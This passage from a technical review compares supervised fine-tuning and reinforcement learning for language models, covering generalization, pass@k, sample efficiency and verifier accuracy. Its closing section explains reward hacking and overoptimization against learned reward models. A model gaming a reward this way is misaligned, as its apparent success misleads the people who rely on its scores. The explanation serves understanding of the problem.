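RL improved every score, while SFT lowered every one. When the rules changed, much of the difference came from the damage done by SFT. The starting model already followed the new direction commands 80.8% of the time, and further SFT almost destroyed this ability. On the card game with new values, RL still scored only 15%. In the rows where the rules changed, RL mostly preserved an ability and improved it somewhat. Its gains on new colours and cities were much larger.

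After each answer in training, the RL model also received a verifier's feedback on its errors and could try again. With equal compute, RL with ten checks per problem raised accuracy under the new card values by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 for RL with one check. Part of RL's advantage may therefore come from feedback during the attempt.

RL still depended on SFT. Without it, the base model wrote long, unstructured answers that the verifier could not score, and every RL run failed. But if too much SFT had fixed the model on the old rule, RL could not restore performance on the new one.

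### More solutions per problem

Hou and colleagues objected that such comparisons give SFT too little data. In their experiments, SFT with one solution per problem matched RL on maths but fell behind on other kinds of reasoning. It caught up when it had as many solutions as RL had made attempts. RL raised the model's average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on maths and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks.

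Most of the extra solutions were wrong. SFT nearly matched RL on the other tasks when trained on 39,000 correct solutions, the number RL had produced during training. It matched RL when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong ones. The wrong solutions may have helped, even though SFT copies everything it is given, because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps.

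Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to better coverage of rare solution methods. They had a larger model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often and solved more non-maths questions with them.

Formatting may explain part of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%, while the model trained on one solution per problem from a larger Qwen model scored 1.1%. Guessing would get about 10%, so the second model was probably not giving its answers in the format the grader required.

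Hou and colleagues tested transfer from maths to other subjects, not from one rule to its opposite. Their findings therefore don't overturn the card-game result, but they do show that it doesn't hold for SFT in general. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause in the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

### When demonstrations nearly solve the task

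Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, asked what RL adds after SFT. Their benchmark contains 1,877 artificial cases of faulty AI training runs. The model reads the settings and log excerpts and must name the fault, compute quantities such as the true batch size, and correct the settings. A program gives partial credit for each part. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the 1,200 demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the cases.

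| Training | Hard cases | Cases with unfamiliar wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| RL alone | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Adding RL to SFT gained little on the hard and unfamiliar cases, the two kinds on which Sagtani and Garg expected it to help. On the hard set, SFT captured three quarters of the possible improvement, and RL added 0.22 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the unfamiliar set, RL added 0.33 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68).

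Their explanation is that the remaining errors were systematic. If the model always forgets one factor when it computes the batch size, for example, all its attempts get the same partial credit, so GRPO has no learning signal. The model's three test answers did get identical scores on 95 of the 160 hard cases it had not fully solved. If this explanation is right, RL should help more when a model's mistakes vary between attempts.

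Sagtani and Garg present this as a hypothesis, and it probably isn't the whole explanation. Answers can get the same partial credit for different mistakes. On the other 65 cases, even three answers were enough to produce different scores, and RL compared eight at a time. The training was also very short, at 60 steps of 128 attempts each (7,680 in total), while DeepSeek used about 5.3 million attempts for R1-Zero. The study covers one small model, one RL run of each kind and demonstrations of a rarely available quality. It shows that RL can be a poor use of resources after excellent SFT, but not that longer RL would have failed.

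The result was different for a related task with more steps. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), an AI agent must find and repair 1, 5 or 10 bugs planted in machine-learning code. The agent edited fewer than half of the buggy files after SFT, but most of them after further RL, which also helped it recover more of the lost performance at every level of difficulty. A long search for bugs can go well or badly in many ways, which may give RL more differences to learn from than a single written diagnosis does.

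### A matched comparison that favours RL

In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) studied inference to the best explanation, such as working out a culprit from clues or a disease from symptoms. They trained two models on the same pool of 2,400 tasks, once with SFT and once with GRPO, and tested them on 11 tasks outside the pool. The paper's main method adds rewards for the quality of the reasoning, but the fairest comparison uses GRPO with a reward for correct answers only.

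| Model | Average change after SFT | Average change after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.41 points | +5.91 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −0.42 points | +3.77 points |

RL beat SFT on all 11 tasks with the first model and on 9 with the second. However, most of the second model's gain came from one task, a set of murder mysteries, where RL raised its score from 26.4% to 56.4%. The average gain on the other ten tasks was about 1.1 points.

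Whether RL helped also depended on the training problems. When Salimi and colleagues used a similar number of general reasoning problems instead, both models did slightly worse on average after RL than before it.

SFT was at a disadvantage because many of the training tasks came without written reasoning, so Salimi and colleagues generated synthetic explanations. SFT reused these fixed explanations, while RL produced four new attempts every time it used a problem. The experiment therefore supports RL over imitating synthetic explanations, but it does not show that RL beats SFT on good solutions.

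### Who wrote the solutions, and how many

These studies disagree partly because they hold different things equal. Chu and colleagues matched compute, Hou and colleagues matched the number of attempts, and Salimi and colleagues matched the tasks. Matching compute suits someone who already has a dataset and a fixed amount of compute, but it can mean repeating the same narrow demonstrations many times. Matching attempts gives SFT a fair amount of text, but someone has to produce all those solutions first.

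Matching the amount of data used for SFT and RL can be too expensive. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trained a model to correct or retract its own false statements. In one test, SFT improved on the base model by 8 percentage points but remained more than 15 points behind RL. The researchers considered making the SFT dataset comparable in size to the RL batches but decided against it because of the cost. They also evaluated the SFT model on only one random seed. The result is useful to someone with the same budget, but it doesn't show how well SFT could have done with as much data as RL.

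The source of the solutions matters as much as their number. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model that processes both images and text kept most of its general abilities when trained on solutions by models of its own family, but lost more when the solutions came from other sources. A correct expert solution can still contain many steps to which the student model assigns low probability, and training on them changes the model more than necessary.

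*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo et al., 2026) surveys several remedies. One is to train the student on its own correct solutions where it has any, and otherwise on its own rewrite of the expert's solution. Another is to collect several answers from a teacher and keep the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. These remedies make SFT data more like the data that RL produces, so comparing RL with SFT on such data tests the value of scores more directly.

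### Faulty software and weak baselines

SFT sometimes does badly because of a programming error. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) examined papers on mixing expert solutions and RL in a single training stage. Those papers reported better results than the usual SFT followed by RL, but several of their SFT baselines came from faulty software.

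To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into small parts and adds up their gradients before it changes the weights. A bug in one memory-saving option of DeepSpeed, a widely used program, kept only the gradients from the first part. Much of the training data therefore had no effect on the model, and no error message appeared. A second bug, in another program, weighted solutions of different lengths incorrectly.

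| SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Length weighting fixed | 49.1 |
| Gradients fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |

The mixed methods ran on different software, so the gradient bug weakened only the baseline they were compared with. Another paper had no such bug but used a learning rate ten times lower for SFT, which lowered the score by about as much, to 48.3 from the 53.8 reached with better settings.

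On a slightly different set of maths tests, correct SFT on 46,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.2, and following it with RL added almost 5 points, for a score of 57.0. The best mixed method had a reported score of 53.2, although it remained ahead on tests outside maths, by 62.5 to 59.9. For Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less mathematics in pre-training, RL after SFT added almost 10 points, raising the maths score from 33.9 to 43.7.

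The Llama results also show the value of imitating an expert, here R1, whose solutions are well outside what the model would often write by itself. Setlur and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case. The mixed methods started near zero reward on Llama, and the two that Limozin and colleagues reran never got above 30% in training. After SFT on R1's solutions, RL started at about 60%.

A short RL run can be enough after good SFT. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, Qwen gained 3.4 points in 50 steps and 4.8 in 500. Sagtani and Garg used 60 steps but a fifth of that learning rate, which may have limited their gain as much as the number of steps did.

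### What predicts the outcome

The strength of the starting model is one predictor. Yu, He and colleagues trained four models on maths problems with images, drawing the SFT and RL data from the same source. These are the average scores on four benchmarks:

| Model | Before | SFT | RL (GRPO) | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
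| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

SFT did better on the three weaker models and RL did slightly better on the strongest. Yu, He and colleagues explain that a weak model gets nearly everything wrong, so RL has few successes to reinforce. Another possible reason is that the strongest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had less to learn from the solutions because it had generated some of them itself and a larger model in the same family had generated the rest.

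SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as RL on 20,000 problems. Beyond about 10,000 examples, SFT levelled off or got slightly worse, while RL kept improving.

SFT is therefore likely to match or beat RL when the starting model is weak, the solutions are correct and close to the model's own way of writing, and the test resembles the training data. Sagtani and Garg's experiment met most of these conditions. RL can help more when the solutions are narrow, of poor quality or very uneven in length, provided the model sometimes scores above its average. One can check this last condition before running RL by sampling several answers to each problem after SFT and counting how often their scores differ.

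In practice, the choice is often whether to add RL to SFT. For all four models in the table, SFT followed by GRPO did best of the methods shown. The benefit of starting with SFT shrank as the models got stronger, from 3.3 points for the weakest to 1.0 for the strongest. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail, the benefit shrank from 7.0 points to zero.

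## What the learner must already be able to do

Starting with SFT helped weak models most because RL can only reinforce successes that the model already produces. A model's success rate before RL therefore largely determines how much it can learn from RL and how much training that takes.

### Waiting for the first success

A model that solves a problem with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average for its first success. In GRPO, a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail teaches the model nothing, so the probability that a group of G attempts is useful is

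$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Attempts per success | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 10 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts is useful. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model writes an average of ten million tokens per success. Very easy problems are also wasteful, because only 7.7% of groups are useful at a success rate of 99%.

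*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this need for early successes as one of two basic limits of RL on checked answers, along with the lack of credit for individual steps. DAPO discards the useless groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of useful ones, but this doesn't make successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that DAPO needed about three to six times as many samples per batch as other RL algorithms.

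AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because its opponent was as strong as it was, which kept its success rate near 50%. At that rate, almost every group of attempts would be useful. Maths problems don't adjust to the learner in this way.

### How much one score can teach

Information theory measures the same problem in bits. Learning that an event with probability q has happened gives log₂(1/q) bits, so a pass-or-fail score gives on average

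$$p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

A pass-or-fail score gives, on average, 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a success would give about 10 bits, but about 999 of every 1,000 attempts fail, and each failure gives almost no information because it was expected.

A demonstration contains more information when the model assigns it a lower probability. If a model gives each token of a twenty-token solution a probability of one half, the solution contains 20 bits, while the score of an attempt of the same length contains at most 1 bit.

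The difference is much larger for long attempts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the AI governance group Oxford AIGI, estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token of text late in pre-training. An attempt at a hard maths problem took more than 10,000 tokens at the time, which gives RL less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, the essay guesses a million tokens per attempt. It concludes that RL provides a thousand to a million times less information than pre-training for the same compute, depending on the task.

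These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the essay acknowledges that they may matter less than they seem to. A score with partial credit can contain more than one bit. Much of the information in ordinary text is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, builds on this last point. RL often brings large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered. The post proposes that all of RL's few bits concern success, while most of the bits in a cloning loss go to predicting tokens that don't affect the result. As evidence, it says that repeated SFT on a model's own successful attempts works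 worse than RL, but it gives no figures. Hou and colleagues' experiments, in which SFT matched RL once it had enough solutions, don't fit this claim easily.

According to the post, RL still needs a strong starting model. A few bits of relevant information can be enough to correct a policy that is nearly right, but not to learn a language from scratch. Developers therefore add *mid-training* between pre-training and RL, in which the model learns from text that resembles the later task. This raises the model's success rate before RL begins and leaves less for RL to change.

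Scaling up RL also takes a lot of compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare more RL training with letting a model write more before it answers. Matching the gain from 100 times as much compute at answering time typically took 10,000 times as much compute for RL training. Developers could make such increases while RL runs were small, but Ord expects this to become impractical soon.

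### How a better model can solve fewer problems

If RL depends on successes the model already produces, it might make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and for a test it is the average over the test's problems.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

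| | A | B | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 54% | 93% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does four times as well as the base model when each gets one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more of the test when each gets nine or more.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-problem example to explain why such curves cross. RL maximizes the average reward, so a gain of 70 percentage points on A far outweighs a loss of 2 on B. The training signal is also uneven, because with groups of eight, 83% of the groups for A are useful but only 15% of those for B. Both problems also share the same network weights.

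Yue and colleagues looked for this pattern in open Qwen and Llama models, comparing each model before and after RL on maths, programming and problems with images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

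They also followed one RL run over time. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

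Between steps 150 and 450, the model improved by 16 points on its training problems but by only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 fell on both.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. Among the 25 school maths problems they checked, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 and the trained model to 23. In programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible, the base model also overtook the trained model as the number of attempts grew.

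RL also makes a model's answers less varied, which alone could lower pass@k. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, so RL had mostly selected solutions the base model was already likely to write.

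By contrast, a model of the same size that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. A teacher's solutions can contain methods that the student would hardly ever have sampled.

Yue and colleagues suggest why RL behaves differently here than in Go. There are vastly more possible texts than games of Go, so a language model needs its pre-training to find any success. But nearly all its attempts then follow patterns from that pre-training, and most that depart from them are nonsense and get no reward.

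Their results show that RL often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but not that it must. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, three ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on new problems and three slightly below. The runs also used only 2,000 training problems and at most 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k a little, and the researchers left open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model.

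### Evidence that RL mostly sharpens

Several experiments from 2026 agree with Yue and colleagues. In one of Verma's runs, RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Verma concludes that RL does not expand what a model can do. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a drop equivalent to losing one problem out of 30.

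*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gain in pass@1 on physics and competition maths into three parts. *Finishing* is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit, and *reliability* is the gain from being right more often once finished. *Reach* counts the problems that the trained model solves and the base model got wrong in all eight tries, minus the reverse. Reach contributed little, and the base model closed most of the finishing gap when given more tokens. The researchers examined physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In a random sample, nine out of ten of the new steps that a person confirmed also appeared in the base model's attempts.

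Factual recall follows the same pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models before and after RL on three sets of trivia questions. The RL-trained models were well ahead with up to 64 attempts, but the gap was narrower at 256. The paper concludes that RL makes rarely recalled facts easier to reach and mostly doesn't add new ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced the gain to individual tokens. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters write solutions to 120 problems from the AIME competition. Wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its RL-trained version, they inserted the trained model's choice. The two differed at about 4% of positions.

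| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own first choice at the 4% | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice at the 4% | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model opened its answers with "Alright", and that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. Using the base model's most likely tokens at the later positions added little, so the trained model's specific tokens mattered. RL had changed only a few token choices, but they redirected the rest of the solution and nearly doubled its length.

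The mixture also kept much of the base model's variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, it needs both models to run at every token, so it is useful for studying RL but not as a low-compute replacement for it.

### Evidence that RL can expand

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. RL started from a version already trained with SFT. With up to 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems, the RL version solved 96.3% and the SFT version solved 85.7%. The RL version solved 88.2% with up to 8 attempts, which was more than the SFT version solved with 256.

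Averages can hide problems that a model has lost. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) therefore sorts problems by which of the two models solves them. The same can be done here for Yue and colleagues' results on AIME 2024 and for the specifications:

| Solved by | AIME 2024 | Program specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 19 | 256 |
| Only the starting model | 4 | 1 |
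| Only the RL-trained model | 0 | 33 |
| Neither | 7 | 10 |

RL lost some maths problems and gained none, while on the specifications it gained 33 problems and lost one. Its lead on the specifications was still shrinking, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the SFT version would probably have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

Agents that act over many steps also seem to gain more from RL than models that write one answer. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. This held for three RL algorithms and several model families.

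*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that searches documents. After three rounds of RL, its best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best in sixteen. The paper takes this as evidence of new abilities, but sharpening could also produce it. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 50%, the trained model solves it within two attempts 75% of the time, and the base model within sixteen attempts 28% of the time. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models, so sixteen may be too few to tell whether RL added new abilities.

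### Small improvements that multiply

Wang and colleagues suggest how sharpening could itself create an ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵ of the time, or 0.24%. If RL raises each step to 70%, it solves the problem 0.7⁵ of the time, or 17%. The model could learn to do each step more reliably by training only on one-step problems, where it succeeds often.

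To test this, they trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 one-step problems in four artificial symbol systems, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. The product of a model's success rates on the single steps was a good predictor of its success on the whole problem, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills, including some single steps, got worse even as the average improved.

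They count an ability as new if the base model had practically no chance of showing it, which they infer from 128 failed attempts. This definition depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a success rate of 0.24% fails 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 92% of the time. By Yue and colleagues' standard, that model would probably count as already having the ability.

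Li and Liu make this dependence explicit by asking which behaviours a model can produce within a given budget of attempts, search and training. They don't ask whether a solution is possible at all, because a language model gives almost every text some probability above zero. RL *elicits* a behaviour if it was rare but within that budget, and *creates* one if it was outside it. Creating a behaviour usually requires something beyond ordinary sampling, such as tools, search or interaction with an environment, which may be why agents gain more from RL.

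A penalty for diverging from the starting model, as in human-regularized RL, makes it harder for rare behaviour to become common. If the penalty has strength β, a behaviour that starts out r times less likely than another becomes the more likely one only if its reward is higher by more than β ln r. If r is 1,000 and the rewards differ by 1, β must be below about 0.14.

The order of the training problems matters too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RL gets no signal from the problems that most need new methods. A curriculum orders problems from easier to harder, so that each is within reach by the time the model gets to it. Training with a curriculum, RL raised pass@k even at large k.

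*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, similarly concludes that RL mainly sharpens performance on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond those. The evidence supports this view better than either general claim. But nobody has shown that RL on final scores alone can teach a language model something far outside what it already samples, and judging by the arithmetic, doing so would probably take an enormous number of attempts.

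### Demonstrations as a starting point

Imitation can provide the missing successes. If SFT raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the share of useful groups of eight rises from 0.8% to 34%. The demonstrations don't have to be good enough to reach the final level of performance, because RL can improve the model further once it sometimes succeeds.

Jiang and colleagues describe SFT followed by RL as the common practice when good demonstrations and a reliable score are both available. The SFT stage can be very large. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a model for command-line work, was trained on more than 290 billion tokens of SFT data to prepare it for RL.

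*Vela* (2026) measured the benefit of fine-tuning before RL by giving the same RL training on 2,000 tasks to a Qwen model and to a version of it already fine-tuned on records of user behaviour. After RL, the fine-tuned version scored 66.2 on the paper's own benchmark and the original scored 58.5. The original's score after RL was still lower than the fine-tuned version's score before RL.

The two stages need not be separate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SuperRL*, choose between them problem by problem. The model makes several attempts, and if any of them earns a reward, it learns from all of them by RL. If all of them fail, it imitates an expert's solution instead:

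$$L(x)=\begin{cases}L_{\text{RL}}(x) & \text{if any attempt succeeds}\\ L_{\text{SFT}}(x) & \text{if every attempt fails}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts per problem, training uses imitation in 92% of cases when the model's success rate is 1%, but in only 0.4% when its success rate is 50%. The use of imitation therefore decreases automatically as the model improves.

Liu and colleagues trained models on five maths datasets and tested each model on seven. Their method beat plain RL in 24 of the 35 combinations, did worse in 10 and tied in one. Training on school maths problems, for example, raised the score on problems of the same kind from 72.3% to 78.9%.

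Switching to imitation only after failure did badly in two cases. On LIMO, a set of 817 very hard problems, it fell behind plain RL on most tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that there were too few difficult solutions to learn from by imitation. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, it scored 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for plain RL and 38.6% for SFT followed by RL. The method is therefore a sensible default for large, varied datasets, but not a reliable improvement.

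### Rewards for matching an expert's steps

Another use of demonstrations is to make the reward less sparse. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split each expert solution into steps. The model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words and then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between that step and the expert's:

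$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

M is the number of characters in matching stretches of the two steps, and T is their combined length. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The reasoning gets no reward, so the model can think in its own way. Even when no attempt would have solved the whole problem, some attempts usually resemble the expert's step more than others, and GRPO can learn from the difference.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. SFT on these solutions made the model worse, and RL on final answers helped only slightly. The step rewards helped much more, and training with them first and then with ordinary RL gave the best results.

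The reward is still a form of imitation. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the expert's first step is "17 × 20 = 340". A model that writes "17 × 20 = 350" has made a mistake but gets a reward of 0.92. A model that writes "17 × 25 = 425" before subtracting 17 is on a correct path but gets only 0.77. This may explain why adding ordinary RL afterwards helped, since a reward based on the final answer would favor the correct path over the mistake.

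A third method, which Deng and colleagues used for comparison, starts the model near the end of an expert's solution and moves the starting point back as the model improves. In the five-step example, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the problem 30% of the time if it is given the first four steps. Once it has mastered the last step, it can practise the last two.

### When imitation gets in the way

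The simplest way to combine the RL and imitation objectives is to add them, but this can hurt performance. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, maximized the expected reward plus a fixed multiple of the log-probability of the expert's solutions. In their first test, the model earned less reward than it did with RL alone. Some of the changes that made the expert's solutions more likely evidently made the model's own attempts worse.

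Their remedy is to add a small set of weights that learns which supervised updates are useful. These weights are trained to increase how much more reward the model earns from combining supervised learning with RL than from RL alone. For three models, this raised the average score on five maths benchmarks by more than three points over the alternatives.

Chen and colleagues also found that SFT followed by RL did not consistently beat RL alone. This conflicts with Limozin and colleagues' results, where SFT followed by RL did best once the software worked. Different settings may explain part of the conflict. Chen and colleagues ran only about 130 RL updates, at a tenth of Limozin and colleagues' learning rate, and cut answers off at 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. If a model has learned to write long solutions like R1's, such a limit could cut off many that would have been correct.

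*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a different drawback of SFT. It applied RL to a model partway through pre-training, either directly or after SFT. On school maths problems, direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. SFT may have already produced the gain in pass@32, leaving less for RL to add. Unlike direct RL, SFT also weakened the model on six benchmarks outside maths.

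A high score after SFT can also be a poor predictor of the score after RL. Suppose one version of a model solves half of the training problems every time and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 50%, but none of its groups contain both successes and failures, so none are useful for RL. Another version solves every problem 30% of the time. Its pass@1 is lower, but 94% of its groups of eight contain both successes and failures, and RL can improve it on every problem.

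Real models show milder versions of this. *PriFT* (2026) compared several kinds of SFT as preparation for the same RL training. A model trained with Wu and colleagues' modified loss, which reduces learning from unexpected tokens, was better before RL than one trained with ordinary SFT, but it improved less during RL, especially in pass@16. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that, on logic puzzles, a better result after SFT need not mean a better result after RL.

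The trade-off behind these results, described in the survey by Yu and colleagues, is that fitting the demonstrations very closely can remove the alternatives that RL would have explored. Some newer methods therefore raise the probability of the expert's tokens while preserving the relative probabilities of the others. A simple precaution is to measure pass@k as well as pass@1 before starting RL. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, models with a higher pass@k before RL generally also had a higher pass@k afterwards.

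Gaps in the demonstrations are especially hard to repair when they involve rare situations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a medical model to question simulated patients and then choose a treatment. When the demonstrations lacked the right action for a rare high-risk case, RL did not reliably restore it, even though the model could still have sampled it. If such a case makes up 1% of the training data and the model takes the right action in 1% of its attempts at that case, only one attempt in 10,000 overall gives RL a success to learn from.

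## When the score is wrong, late or missing

RL makes successes more common, but the score alone determines what counts as a success. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, training reinforces it as strongly as a right one.

### Harder tasks need stricter verifiers

A verifier can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Let t be the share of correct answers it accepts, f the share of wrong answers it accepts, and p the policy's success rate. The share of rewarded answers that are actually correct is then

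$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}$$

The example verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. The last column gives the highest f at which 90% of rewarded answers would still be correct.

| Policy's success rate | Answers rewarded | Rewarded answers that are correct | Highest acceptable f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 98% | 11% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 72% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 0.01% |

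A verifier that is nearly perfect on easy problems can be almost useless on hard ones, where correct answers are rare and most of the answers it accepts may be wrong. Screening for rare diseases has the same problem, since most positive results can be false alarms even when the test is good.

How much harm this does depends on whether the accepted wrong answers have something in common. If the verifier errs at random, a wrong answer earns f = 0.02 on average and a correct one earns t = 1. At a success rate of p, the expected reward is f + (t − f)p, which is still highest for a policy that is always right. The errors only multiply the average gradient by 0.98, but they add a lot of noise. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 16% of groups of eight attempts contain a reward, compared with 0.8% for a perfect verifier, and 19 out of 20 rewards go to wrong answers. These misdirected updates cancel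 out only over many attempts.

Now suppose the 2% of wrong answers that the verifier accepts all make the same mistake, and the verifier accepts that mistake every time. The policy can then score 1 either by answering correctly or by making this mistake. The weighting rule for a round of improvement, π_new ∝ π_old e^{A/β}, multiplies the probabilities of both by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. A policy that starts with a success rate of 5% ends up right 72% of the time. One that starts at 0.1% ends up right less than 5% of the time, even though it scores 1 on every attempt. Actual training can do worse, because whichever way of scoring 1 is more common at the start also gets reinforced more often.

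A policy can score well without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called *reward hacking*. The self-taught cars did this when they drove around the stop line at red lights. A verifier can also reject correct answers. If it does so at random, it only slows learning, but if it always rejects one valid form of answer, it trains the policy to avoid that form.

### Too much optimization against a learned judge

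A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so its errors usually follow patterns that a policy can learn to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every version of a policy would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one.

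The score from the smaller model kept rising during training. The "true" score from the large one rose, peaked and then fell. For RL, they could describe it well with

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the curve looks like this:

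| Distance from the starting policy, d | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score, compared with the start | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

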